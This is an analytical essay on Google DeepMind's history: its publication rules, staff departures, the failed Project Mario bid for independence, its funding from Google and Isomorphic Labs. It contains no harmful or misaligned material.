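People with complaints about DeepMind may also be harder to hear from than people with fond memories. In November 2026, Wilkins reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that London employees were increasingly frustrated by contract terms that restrict what they can say. The disputed clauses ban criticism for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google replied that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has already changed the contracts for new employees, but researchers want it to amend the old agreements too. A former employee who wasn't sure of Google's position would have had good reason to stay anonymous or say nothing.

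### The rules tighten

If the freedom to publish attracted researchers, DeepMind should have become less attractive when it restricted that freedom. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had introduced tougher internal review, more bureaucracy and a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategically sensitive. Researchers found it especially hard to publish anything that exposed weaknesses in Google's products or gave competitors a useful technique. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could go on contributing to the field.

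In *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian start-up that builds AI for scientists, called the restrictions "the end of an era of openness and collaboration in AI research". She said it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. That seems too strong. The embargo was for sensitive work on generative AI, and Google had little to lose by giving biologists protein structures, though the tougher reviews may have affected other research.

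Sixteen months later, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, reported an analysis by Zeki Data that appeared to show the damage. Zeki, a British company that sells information about where skilled people work, had tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. DeepMind's share of hires for such jobs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had fallen from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, its number of arrivals for every departure had fallen from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

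The fall in DeepMind's share of hires does not necessarily mean that it hired fewer people. If the companies in the comparison hire 1,000 people between them and 490 go to DeepMind, its share is 49%. If the total then grows to 2,634 and DeepMind again hires 490, its share falls to 18.6%.

Something like this could well have happened, because DeepMind's competitors grew very fast. By Zeki's count, the number of researchers and engineers has risen by about 97% a year at OpenAI since 2022, and by 152% at Anthropic. Three years at those rates would make OpenAI's staff nearly eight times as large and Anthropic's sixteen times. DeepMind's grew by 27% a year, enough to double in about three years. Nolan doesn't give the raw numbers of hires, so we can't tell from the fall in share whether DeepMind became less attractive to researchers or just had more competitors. The fall still indicates that DeepMind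 lost its dominance in Europe, which would matter to Google whatever the cause.

The ratio of arrivals to departures is better evidence of a problem, but it also tends to fall as a laboratory grows. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 staff hires 240 people a year and loses 2% of its staff, or 20 people. That is 12 arrivals per departure. If it grows to 2,000 staff and still hires 240 people a year, the same 2% is 40 people and the ratio halves to 6, even though staff are no more likely to leave. For the ratio to fall to 2, the laboratory would have to lose 120 people a year, or 6% of its staff. Growth might therefore explain part of the fall in DeepMind's ratio, but on these numbers the rate of leaving would still have had to triple.

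Both ends of the comparison also have problems. The merger with Google Brain came at the start of the quarter in which Zeki found 12 arrivals per departure. If Zeki counted people from Brain as new arrivals when they changed the employer on their online profiles, that figure is much too high, and Nolan doesn't say whether it did. At the other end, Zeki compiled its data in August 2026, about halfway through the third quarter and during a run of well-known departures. Meta also had a low ratio in 2025, at 3 to 1, though OpenAI's was 5.7 to 1 and Anthropic's was 22 to 1.

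### Why people left

Even if DeepMind did become much less attractive, the 2025 publication rules can't have started the decline, because Smith was already writing about an exodus in November 2023. By his count, 16 former DeepMind employees had founded companies in the previous twelve months, up from 7 in the year before.

Publishing may also have become harder before 2025. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told his staff to hold off sharing their work with the outside world, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Slashdot (2023). Dean was talking to Google's own researchers, and DeepMind was still a separate laboratory. His instruction may have affected what people at DeepMind expected after the merger two months later, but it can't explain departures before then.

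The people who left in 2023 gave Smith various reasons, but none cited a ban on publishing. One former research scientist wasn't sure his fundamental research would survive the push for products. Jayakumar said morale was low among people doing that sort of work, who felt that "what we were hired to do is no longer the priority", though he thought the change was right and said he would have worried more if Google had stuck to open-ended research. Others wanted DeepMind to be more commercial. Arthur Mensch, who left to co-found the French AI company Mistral, said it was "not innovative enough", and another founder complained that a big listed company was too nervous about releasing imperfect products.

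Money was a factor too. An investor close to DeepMind told Smith that recruiters were ringing its researchers and promising salaries of $700,000 or $800,000. By 2026 the offers were even better, and five current and former employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash-heavy bids from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, poor morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Shares in Alphabet, already one of the world's most valuable companies, are much less likely to multiply in value.

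Google's position had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported in August that its models were not competitive with the best American ones on tests of intelligence and coding, and that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed two release dates. Researchers who want to work on the best system have a reason to leave a laboratory that has fallen behind, however much it lets them publish. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* does not include publishing in its list of what top researchers weigh when they choose an employer: financial rewards, computing power, the company's chances of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders to use that power responsibly.

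Where people went is better evidence of why they left than the reasons they gave. In the year to August 2026, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the details of how they train their best models, so someone who left mainly to publish would have been better off at a university. Anthropic does publish a lot of AI safety research, so a few of these people may have gained some freedom to publish, but this is unlikely to explain most of the moves.

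Zeki's breakdown by specialism seems to fit the publication theory better, but pay could also explain it. People who worked on language models and systems that combine text with images made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners, while DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. The embargo on generative AI papers may have driven language-model specialists away, but they are also the people rivals will pay most for.

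Nolan describes the language-model figures as a net loss, which isn't quite right if DeepMind was hiring two people for each one it lost. If 100 people left and 200 joined, about 19 of the leavers and 31 of the joiners would be language-model specialists. DeepMind would have ended up with more of these specialists, though they would make up a smaller proportion of its staff.

The gains in machine learning for science are some of the better evidence that DeepMind's reputation still helps it recruit, at least among scientists. But that reputation hasn't been enough to keep the scientists who earned it. By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 authors named on the AlphaFold 2 paper have left. Famous scientists who attract colleagues to a lab can also draw them to a competitor when they leave. Jumper went to Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel,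 soon followed him there.

Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, went to OpenAI within days of Jumper's announcement. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his team from his start-up, Character.ai. Jumper left despite his Nobel Prize and Shazeer despite that deal, so a six-month delay to some papers was probably not DeepMind's main problem in keeping researchers.

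Zeki is a reasonable source for where people work, although it relies on public information and may miss some of them. It is weaker on why they moved, because career histories don't record motives and a company that sells talent data benefits from a dramatic story about talent. The loss of open-ended research is a better-supported reason for leaving than the publication rules, since former staff were complaining about it in 2023 and still were in 2026. The two are easy to confuse because they came from the same change of priorities at Google.

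### Whether recruits were misled

DeepMind's defenders can say that none of this is sinister. Universities advertise their famous professors, and companies in many industries let scientists publish because good scientists expect it. Ahmed's results suggest that American AI companies publish partly to recruit. If DeepMind did the same, it was hardly different from its competitors. No known hiring plan shows anyone at DeepMind choosing a scientific problem because it would appeal to recruits.

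DeepMind's recruiting pitch was not very deceptive, because many recruits got to do the research they were promised. For roughly nine years after the company's sale to Google, they published that research in the world's best journals.

The promise eventually stopped holding for some of them. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," a former engineer told Nolan, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." The grievance is fair, but the complaint is that DeepMind stopped doing open-ended research, which is nearly the opposite of saying that the research was a front. If DeepMind had meant the science only as a way to recruit people, it waited a remarkably long time to move them to product work, and it did so only after ChatGPT had alarmed Google.

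Critics have a stronger case about people who joined to do science and ended up on Gemini. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that some of the original AlphaFold authors moved to Gemini-related projects when DeepMind broke up the team. A scientific project had thus supplied staff for general AI, whether or not anyone intended it to. DeepMind hired them before Gemini existed, so it can't have had that job in mind, but it may well have expected to use them on general AI eventually. General AI had been the company's stated goal since 2010, though, and anyone who looked the company up before applying would have known that.

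## What scientific success bought in autonomy from Google

DeepMind could offer researchers something like a university job only because Google mostly left it alone. Critics say DeepMind's scientific fame kept Google at a distance, and that its leaders pursued fame partly for that reason. The claim holds up better for some kinds of autonomy than for others. DeepMind wanted to choose its own research and to run itself from London, with its own managers and rules. Its founders also wanted legal control over what they built, so that Google couldn't use an AGI however it liked.

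### What Google agreed to in 2014

When they sold to Google, the founders kept DeepMind in London, and Hassabis was free to do pure research without worrying about products. Google also agreed to an ethics board that would oversee the use of DeepMind's technology.

The founders seem to have given up money for that board. Olson told Keen On America that Facebook had offered $800 million, but the founders wanted a board whose independent members would have legal control over any AGI, and Mark Zuckerberg refused. Google offered $650 million and accepted the board. Hassabis owned 21% of DeepMind, according to a filing cited in Dastin's Reuters investigation. If Olson's figures are right, choosing Google cost him more than $31 million. He may have had other reasons to prefer Google, such as Page's enthusiasm for AGI. Still, the founders insisted on the board in private and at their own expense,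 which makes it hard to dismiss as a publicity device.

Google kept this promise badly, if at all. Olson says the ethics board "never actually happened". Hodson reported in 2019 that a contract gave such a board control of any AGI that DeepMind created, and a source told him that all three founders sat on it. Both accounts could be true if the board existed formally but did nothing. Google has never said who the members were, so outsiders can't tell whether that was the case.

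Suleyman kept pushing for outside oversight. In a September 2023 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he said that he had spent a huge amount of his ten years at DeepMind on it, and that "power doesn't want that". He got a weaker version in 2019, when Google announced a board of outsiders to advise on sensitive technologies. The board had no legal power to block anything and would have seen only what Google and DeepMind chose to show it. It fell apart within a week. Campaigners objected to the appointment of the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over her past remarks about gay and transgender people, and other members resigned. By Suleyman's account, protesters brought down a board that Google's executives had let him set up.

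### Project Mario

A much bigger bid for control began in 2015, when Google reorganised itself under Alphabet, whose units could operate as separate businesses. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to be one of those units. Three people told Dastin that Alphabet's executives, including Ruth Porat, then the finance chief, opposed this, arguing that AI was too strategic to let go. They also noted that DeepMind's only customer was Google, while Google's self-driving car unit, which soon became a separate company called Waymo, could expect to sell to the public and to other businesses.

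Olson gives a different account of the beginning, in which the founders heard that DeepMind could spin out as well and spent years working out how with lawyers. Perhaps different executives gave them different answers.

The talks were called Project Mario. One proposal would have given DeepMind a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the board decided by simple majority, either side would have needed two of the independents to reach five votes. That would have been a large gain for DeepMind, because a subsidiary normally has to do what its owner wants. Alphabet would have been funding a laboratory that could outvote it six to three with the support of all the independents.

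According to Olson, the founders wanted former political leaders on the new company's board and were approaching people like Al Gore and Barack Obama. She also found that Google signed a term sheet (an outline of a deal that the parties expect to turn into a contract) agreeing to give the company $15 billion over ten years.

In 2017 DeepMind flew its staff to Scotland for a retreat. Hassabis and other leaders announced there that they planned to break away from Google, three people familiar with the event told Dastin. Olson says the staff loved the idea. Whether or not the founders intended it, the announcement made it harder for Google to refuse, since a refusal would now disappoint the whole laboratory.

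The founders wanted independence so that they could control how people would use AGI. According to 2021 press reports quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, they believed that AI this powerful "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". The Facebook episode suggests that they meant it, at least in 2014.

It's less clear that Hassabis wanted to share control with people outside his own circle. Some who know him told Dastin that he wanted to act alone because he believes he is the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. Four people said he also turned down an approach from OpenAI around 2019. Two of them said OpenAI had proposed a pact under which either laboratory would tell the other if it got close to AGI, and the two would then work together. Someone whose main worry was a single company controlling AGI might have been expected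 to take an interest. Hassabis may have distrusted OpenAI, which had hired several of his former staff. But a board with three seats for DeepMind would have given him far more influence than a pact between equals.

Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). DeepMind's leaders had suggested several structures, including a partial spin-out and a legal form used by non-profit groups. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind. From then on, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work, nearly the reverse of what the founders had asked for in 2014. Hassabis told the entire staff at a meeting, and Olson says the vast majority were very disappointed. Google has since told Reuters only that DeepMind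 looked for "the best structure to achieve its goals" and that this changes over time.

Alphabet's objections had grown stronger during the talks. AI looked more strategically important in 2021 than it had in 2015, and DeepMind still had one customer. In its accounts for 2024, DeepMind (2025) still describes its business as providing research and development to other companies in the group. Hassabis had also lost his protector when Page handed Alphabet to Sundar Pichai in December 2019. Olson thinks losing this link to the top did DeepMind a lot of harm.

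The founders' bargaining position had also weakened. In 2014 they owned a company that several rich buyers wanted, so they could turn down anyone who refused their terms. After the sale they could threaten to resign, but DeepMind's technology, computers and name would have stayed with Google. Term sheets usually aren't binding, so they had little basis to sue over the $15 billion.

### Did the landmarks help the bid?

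The critics' case depends heavily on one sentence in Dastin's article. In it, people aware of Hassabis's efforts said he sought more ways for DeepMind to make its mark, to help with the break from Google. If they are right, he wanted scientific success partly as a bargaining tool.

The sentence is weaker evidence than it looks. Dastin doesn't say how many people it's based on, as he usually does, and he doesn't name a project that Hassabis picked for the purpose. The article moves from the Scotland retreat to this remark and then to the protein work, so a reader naturally connects the three. But Hassabis had apparently settled on proteins in March 2016, a year before the retreat, so the retreat can't explain the choice of problem. It could still explain how hard DeepMind pushed the project and how heavily it publicized the results. Hassabis may also have chosen proteins with independence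 in mind, because he had been asking for it since 2015.

Fame could have helped DeepMind gain autonomy from Google. A former president is more likely to join the board of a laboratory he has heard of. Outside investors are more likely to back it, which would have partly answered the complaint that DeepMind depended on Google. Google would also look worse if it took away the independence of a laboratory that people admired. Hodson thought that good publicity gave DeepMind leverage, presumably for reasons like these.

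The term sheet is the best evidence that the leverage worked. By Dastin's account, Alphabet's executives ruled out a spin-off. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol, and at some point Google signed the term sheet, which promised $15 billion to an independent DeepMind. This is roughly what one would expect if success changed Google's mind. However, Olson doesn't date the term sheet or report anyone at Google citing AlphaGo as a reason to sign it. If she is also right that Google was open to a spin-out from the start, then Google didn't change its mind.

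AlphaFold fits the critics' theory much worse. Its second win at CASP, in November 2020, was DeepMind's most important scientific result, so it should have been the one most likely to secure legal independence, but Alphabet ended the talks five months later.

One problem was that success made DeepMind more valuable to keep. Suppose Alphabet values DeepMind at $10 billion and expects to lose a fifth of that through resignations if it refuses a spin-out, but half if it agrees. Refusing leaves it with $8 billion and agreeing leaves it with $5 billion, so it is $3 billion better off refusing. If a scientific triumph doubles DeepMind's value and the same percentages apply, Alphabet is $6 billion better off refusing.

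These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. Fame would have helped the founders only if it also made a mass walkout much more likely or a spun-off DeepMind much more useful to Google. Nothing suggests that half the laboratory was ready to leave in 2021, however disappointed people were.

AlphaFold did lead to a separate company, though not the one the founders had been asking for. Later in 2021, Alphabet launched Isomorphic Labs, with Hassabis in charge. Neither of the old objections applied, because a drug company can find customers outside Google and giving it some independence wouldn't take AGI out of Alphabet's control.

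### Research and the London base

DeepMind was far more successful at keeping its freedom to choose its research. Olson says that Google left it entirely alone in the early years, and DeepMind kept much of that freedom until late 2022. Its approach to language models is the best example. Suleyman was excited about them a couple of years before ChatGPT, but Hassabis was more interested in games and in trying many routes to AGI, and DeepMind mostly followed Hassabis. Google would probably have ordered a more closely managed subsidiary to build whatever its search business might need. DeepMind did some practical work for Google, such as making its data centres more efficient, but that work didn't set the laboratory's direction.

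Fame can't be the reason DeepMind got this freedom, since the freedom was part of the 2014 deal. It is harder to say whether fame helped preserve it, because there are several other explanations for why it lasted.

Page's support can explain DeepMind's autonomy only while he was in charge. He trusted Hassabis and believed in AGI, so DeepMind hardly needed scientific success to protect it then. But it went on choosing its own research for nearly three years after he handed over to Pichai, whom The Spectator describes as more commercially minded, so something else must have been protecting it by that point.

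Google's fear of losing staff would explain DeepMind's autonomy throughout the period. OpenAI launched in late 2015 with several people who had worked at DeepMind. Former employees told Dastin that some of those who left thought a non-profit was a safer place to develop AI than a for-profit company. Google therefore had good reason to keep the remaining researchers happy, and letting them work on what they liked was an effective way to do so. This explanation is hard to separate from the critics' explanation, because each famous result also made the people behind it more attractive to competitors.

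The founders' bargaining in 2014 only partly explains DeepMind's autonomy. They negotiated for both research freedom and an ethics board, but only the research freedom had much effect. Evidently, a promise made at the sale held only if Google didn't mind keeping it.

DeepMind's independence cost Google money, but Google may not have minded because it had another laboratory doing AI research. Google Brain, based in the United States, did work closer to Google's products, including the research on the Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

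DeepMind's scientific successes probably helped protect its autonomy from Google. They gave Google's management an answer when investors or colleagues asked what the laboratory was for, and they made it awkward to interfere. Shutting down the protein project in 2019, after it had beaten every competing group, would have been embarrassing to explain. This is an inference from incentives, and no executive is on record as saying that Google left DeepMind alone because of AlphaGo or AlphaFold.

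A single competitor's product was enough to end this protection. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Pichai demanded that DeepMind switch to building a large language model, in what The Spectator calls a "code red" mission. The merger with Google Brain followed in April 2023. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described it as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Hassabis said in his announcement, published by Google DeepMind, that the company needed to work faster and "simplify the way we make decisions". Until then, according to ITPro's *Demis Hassabis*, DeepMind had run its own ethics reviews and felt less pressure from Alphabet.

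Hassabis personally gained from the merger, because Pichai put him in charge of the combined laboratory. Olson names Jeff Dean as the person who might otherwise have got the job. AlphaFold may have helped Hassabis get it, though Pichai hasn't said so. If it did, it won him power inside Google but not independence from it. He could now direct far more researchers, but towards products that Google urgently wanted.

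The London base lasted longer, but it too looks weaker in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, spoke to three DeepMind engineers who thought power was moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. One said reporting lines had been shifting away from Hassabis for a while before he gave up the chief executive's job. His successor runs the laboratory from California and reports to Pichai, but does not have the title of chief executive. Other engineers, quoted in Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), feared that the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down.

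Google disputes this, saying that London remains central, that much of the leadership will stay there, and that DeepMind will keep its research autonomy. The engineers are anonymous and were speaking at a bad time for the company, so they may exaggerate. But Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that some researchers also say work on Gemini is displacing open-ended science. This complaint concerns their daily work, so it would matter even if every manager stayed in London. All of this happened after Hassabis and Jumper won the Nobel, so the prize evidently didn't give DeepMind lasting protection.

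### Control over how Google uses the technology

Scientific success won DeepMind no visible concessions from Google on the military use of AI, an issue DeepMind's founders had cared about enough to turn down Facebook. In February 2025, four months after the chemistry Nobel announcement, Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

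Many DeepMind researchers objected. More than 580 Google employees, including senior people at DeepMind, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June and said that months of lobbying inside the company had failed. In May, some of the London staff launched a union bid, which Nolan traces to the dropped weapons pledge. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. These employees wanted to use collective bargaining to gain some of the influence that the founders had sought unsuccessfully through a new company.

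An independent DeepMind might have signed the same deal. OpenAI is independent of Google, and it reached a similar agreement with the Pentagon. But Anthropic, also independent, refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. Alphabet needed no outside votes to approve DeepMind's deal, but under the nine-member board proposed in Project Mario, it would have needed at least two.

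## What scientific success bought in money from Google

DeepMind's founders never got their separate company, so the laboratory has depended on Google's money since 2014. Critics say its scientific fame helped keep that money coming. DeepMind's British company files public accounts every year that show roughly how much Google paid, but it is harder to work out why.

### The accounts

DeepMind used to lose a lot of money. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* puts its 2019 loss at $649 million, on revenue of £265.5 million. In 2020 its revenue more than tripled and it made its first profit. It then made a profit every year through 2024, the latest year covered by DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*.

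| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £266 million | loss of $649 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | profit of £44 million |
| 2021 | £1,365 million | profit of £102 million |
| 2022 | £1,081 million | profit of £61 million |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | profit of £113 million |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | profit of £174 million |

Most of the money goes on people. Staff and related costs were £473 million in 2019, £595 million in 2022, £826 million in 2023 and £1,012 million in 2024.

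According to press reports at the time, Alphabet also wrote off a debt of about £1.1 billion in 2019 that DeepMind owed to another company in the group. That matches a "capital contribution" of £1,115 million in the later accounts. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers 2023, defines this as money that the owners have put in and can't ask to have back. DeepMind had presumably spent it already, so Alphabet was mostly admitting that it didn't expect repayment.

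According to British filings cited in Dastin's Reuters investigation, DeepMind had revenue of more than $7.8 billion over the five years to 2024, all of it from inside Alphabet, and has spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital on operating expenses. The $9.6 billion probably covers a longer period, perhaps going back to the sale, because DeepMind reported a profit in each of those five years, so its costs must have been lower than its revenue.

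### Why the profits mean so little

All of DeepMind's revenue comes from other Alphabet companies, which pay it for research. If the research costs 100 a year and Google pays 80 for it, DeepMind reports a loss of 20. If Google pays 110 instead, DeepMind reports a profit of 10 for the same work. Google's costs rise by 30, so Alphabet as a whole is no better off.

This needn't be improper. Tax authorities expect companies in the same group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would, and a common method is to add a margin to the cost of the work. DeepMind says its fees include a margin. It gave no specific reason for the jump in revenue in 2020. ITPro mentions a suggestion that "creative accounting" lay behind it, but a new pricing arrangement would be enough to explain it.

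DeepMind's later revenue figures look very much like its costs plus a margin. In 2022 its administration costs, which are nearly all of its costs, fell by £244 million and its revenue fell by £284 million. The next year costs rose by £381 million and revenue by £446 million. In 2024 costs fell by £277 million and revenue by £202 million. Customers don't normally pay a business less because its costs have fallen. Revenue is also a poor measure of how much anyone admired the science, since it fell both in 2022, when the AlphaFold database passed 200 million structures, and in 2024, the year of the Nobel.

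DeepMind's staff come from Alphabet too, employed by other companies in the group that charge DeepMind for their work. At the end of 2024 the only physical assets on its books were £176,000 of furniture and fittings, so the computers it uses must belong to someone else, presumably Google. Its profit is therefore the difference between what Alphabet companies pay it and what it pays out, mostly to other Alphabet companies. Revenue was about 10% above administration costs in 2023 and about 19% above in 2024. If revenue had stayed 10% above costs, operating profit for 2024 would have been roughly half as large.

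DeepMind's losses before 2020 are as hard to interpret as its later profits, because Google may have paid DeepMind less than the research was worth to it. The figures therefore don't justify critics in treating the losses as the price of prestige, or Google's defenders in treating the profits as proof of commercial success.

### What Google received

After the sale, Hassabis set up a division to apply DeepMind's research to Google's businesses. It made Google's data centres more efficient and later helped Android phone batteries last longer. According to Dastin, it produced no new businesses. Small savings add up across Google's many data centres, but it's hard to know how much of DeepMind's cost they covered.

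Google's return from DeepMind has been easier to see since the merger with Google Brain. DeepMind's image editor, Nano Banana, brought 13 million new users to the Gemini app in four days in September 2025. In a 2026 Fortune interview, *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*, Hassabis called DeepMind the "engine room" of Google, supplying models for products such as Search, YouTube and Chrome.

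Hassabis also argued in the interview that Google needs commercial success to keep offering things like AlphaFold for free. By this account, general AI products pay for the science, whereas critics say the science secures money for general AI. But Hassabis was speaking in 2026, when DeepMind had popular products, and his argument doesn't apply to the earlier years when Google funded the laboratory without them.

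In those years, some investors and researchers doubted that the work on games would ever pay off. "They produced exquisite toys," one person who had done business with Hassabis told Dastin. A spokesperson defending Google's broader AI record said that anyone familiar with the industry recognises the importance of the company's research "to our technical and commercial success".

Google's reply is true of its research as a whole, but that includes Google Brain's work on the Transformer, which has probably earned Google far more than AlphaGo has. Hassabis told Fortune that about 90% of the modern AI industry builds on technology or discoveries from one of the two laboratories. Nobody can check that figure, and it doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to DeepMind. Still, "toys" is too harsh for AlphaGo, which was an early demonstration of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error),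 a method AI companies now use to train their best language models.

Shareholders once worried that DeepMind was playing games, but their complaints have since changed. In 2025 Gene Munster, whose firm had sold about $14 million of Alphabet shares, compared Google to a team with "all the talent" that doesn't win the championship. Shareholders now worry that Google is spending too much on the race to sell AI. In October 2026 Alphabet lost $482 billion in market value in one day, its largest one-day loss ever. International Business Times UK's *Google Parent Alphabet Bleeds $482B in Single Day* (2026) attributes the fall to disappointing growth in search and the rising cost of AI infrastructure, despite strong demand for Google's AI cloud services.

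### AlphaFold and the drug company

AlphaFold brought Google prestige but little revenue, and Scientific American says that Hassabis's decision to give it away reportedly caused friction inside the company.

If Google was paying DeepMind for prestige, it should have been delighted with AlphaFold. At DeepMind's average staff cost in 2019, the team's two dozen people would have cost around £8 million a year, plus computing, which is a small sum for a share of a Nobel Prize. If people at Google objected anyway, at least some of them judged research by the money it brought in. The objectors lost the argument, and the evidence for their motives is thin because they are anonymous and nobody has said how strongly they felt.

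DeepMind was less generous with AlphaFold 3. In 2024 it made the trained model available for academic research. By then Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug company, hoped to make money from predicting how proteins interact with drugs.

Isomorphic designs its own drugs, mainly for cancer and immune disorders, and works with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson, according to Koopman's *Google DeepMind's London AI drug spinout eyes $50bn valuation* (2026). TrustList's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5 billion Series C* reports that Isomorphic added a research collaboration with MSD, another large drug company, in November 2026. Hassabis told Fortune in February that Isomorphic had about 17 drug programmes under way.

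However, Koopman reported in October that Isomorphic had not yet tested any of its own drugs in people. It aimed to start by the end of 2026, and when Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced new funding on 17 November, it still described clinical trials as a future step.

The date for Isomorphic's first clinical trials has slipped at least once. In early 2025 Hassabis said that the company would have drugs in trials by the end of that year. In July its president, Colin Murdoch, told Nolan (2025) that it was getting ready to start. By February 2026 Hassabis was saying only that Isomorphic would "start going towards clinical trials" by the end of the year if the early laboratory work succeeded. A delay of a year or so is not very damning in an industry where, according to Hassabis, a drug takes about ten years on average to reach the market and only about 10% succeed.

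Investors seem willing to wait. Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November, a total of $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). It hasn't disclosed its valuation in the latest round, but *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* (Dina, 2026) reported talks at up to $50 billion.

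Isomorphic's fundraising is a much better test of commercial value than DeepMind's own revenue, because investors such as Sequoia and Temasek could have put their money elsewhere. Some of the $7.7 billion came from Alphabet and its investment arms, GV and CapitalG, but Isomorphic is still the best example of DeepMind's famous science attracting money. The Nobel may have helped, since all three rounds came after it, but so did a boom in AI investment.

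Isomorphic gives the critics' case little support, though. Its investors are buying a share of future drugs, and their money pays for drug discovery rather than AGI. Isomorphic also arrived too late to explain why Google paid for DeepMind through the 2010s.

### The trading project

Hassabis looked for income outside Google long before Isomorphic existed. In December 2015, according to Dastin, a team from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, came to London to discuss using DeepMind's AI for financial trading. Hassabis told them DeepMind was like the Apollo programme, and one person familiar with the meeting said talk of markets sounded "grubby" after that. The two companies sketched a project called DeepTick, but DeepMind later decided to carry on alone. Its programs sometimes beat the market in simulations, but Hassabis didn't make the project a priority and it faded away.

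Mallaby writes instead in his biography that Hassabis built the trading operation in secret to help fund DeepMind's independence from Google. This suggests that Hassabis didn't consider markets a distraction.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. BlackRock and the staff who worked on the plan knew about it, so Hassabis was presumably keeping it secret from Google. Staff who didn't know what the money was for might well have taken his discretion for lack of interest. Or he may have cared about the project at first and lost heart when the markets proved difficult.

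The timing supports Mallaby's account of the motive. The talks with BlackRock began the year Hassabis first sought independence, and trading profits would have been a good answer to Alphabet's objection that DeepMind had only one customer. To cover its 2019 staff costs from a 10% annual return, DeepMind would have had to invest £4.7 billion, which might be one reason it talked to BlackRock. Dastin is probably more reliable on how the project ended, because several former insiders told him about it.

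If Mallaby is right, Hassabis wanted money that didn't depend on what Google thought of him, and wasn't counting on scientific fame to pay for DeepMind. But the project started three months before the match in Seoul, when DeepMind was much less famous.

### Prestige or strategic value?

The main alternative to prestige as an explanation for Google's funding is that Google expected DeepMind's AI to give it an advantage over its competitors, or at least to stop them from gaining one. No budget papers explaining Google's managers' reasons have become public, so the two explanations have to be tested against what Google did.

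Google's spending on DeepMind should have risen after famous results if it was paying for prestige, and when competition increased if it was paying for strategic value. DeepMind's accounts provide some support for both explanations. Revenue, which mostly reflects costs, rose by 65% in 2021, just after AlphaFold 2 won CASP. Staff costs rose by 39% in 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Administration costs fell by about a fifth in 2022, although DeepMind's science was more admired than ever. But DeepMind attributed the fall in that year's accounts to lower staff costs, including pay in shares, which can change without anyone deciding to cut research.

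Google's other decisions suggest more clearly that it valued DeepMind for strategic reasons. It bought DeepMind before AlphaGo or AlphaFold existed, and Hassabis told Fortune he had suggested to Page that it might turn out to be Google's most important acquisition ever. Alphabet later refused to let DeepMind become a separate company. It could still have gained plenty of prestige from a separate DeepMind that it partly owned, but it would have had less control over the technology.

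Alphabet has also funded expensive, unprofitable technology that won no scientific prizes, such as Waymo's self-driving cars, which it supported through many years of losses. In 2026 Google planned to spend up to $205 billion to support its AI ambitions, more than a hundred times DeepMind's costs in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Since Google was willing to spend that much to keep up in AI, it didn't need a Nobel to persuade it to fund an AI laboratory.

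DeepMind was also cheap compared with what Google had to lose. Dastin's total of $9.6 billion is about 2% of what Alphabet's shareholders lost on that day in October 2026, partly because of disappointing search growth. If Google's managers thought in 2016 that DeepMind had even a small chance of protecting the search business from a rival's AI, they could have justified the whole cost regardless of what DeepMind published in *Nature*.

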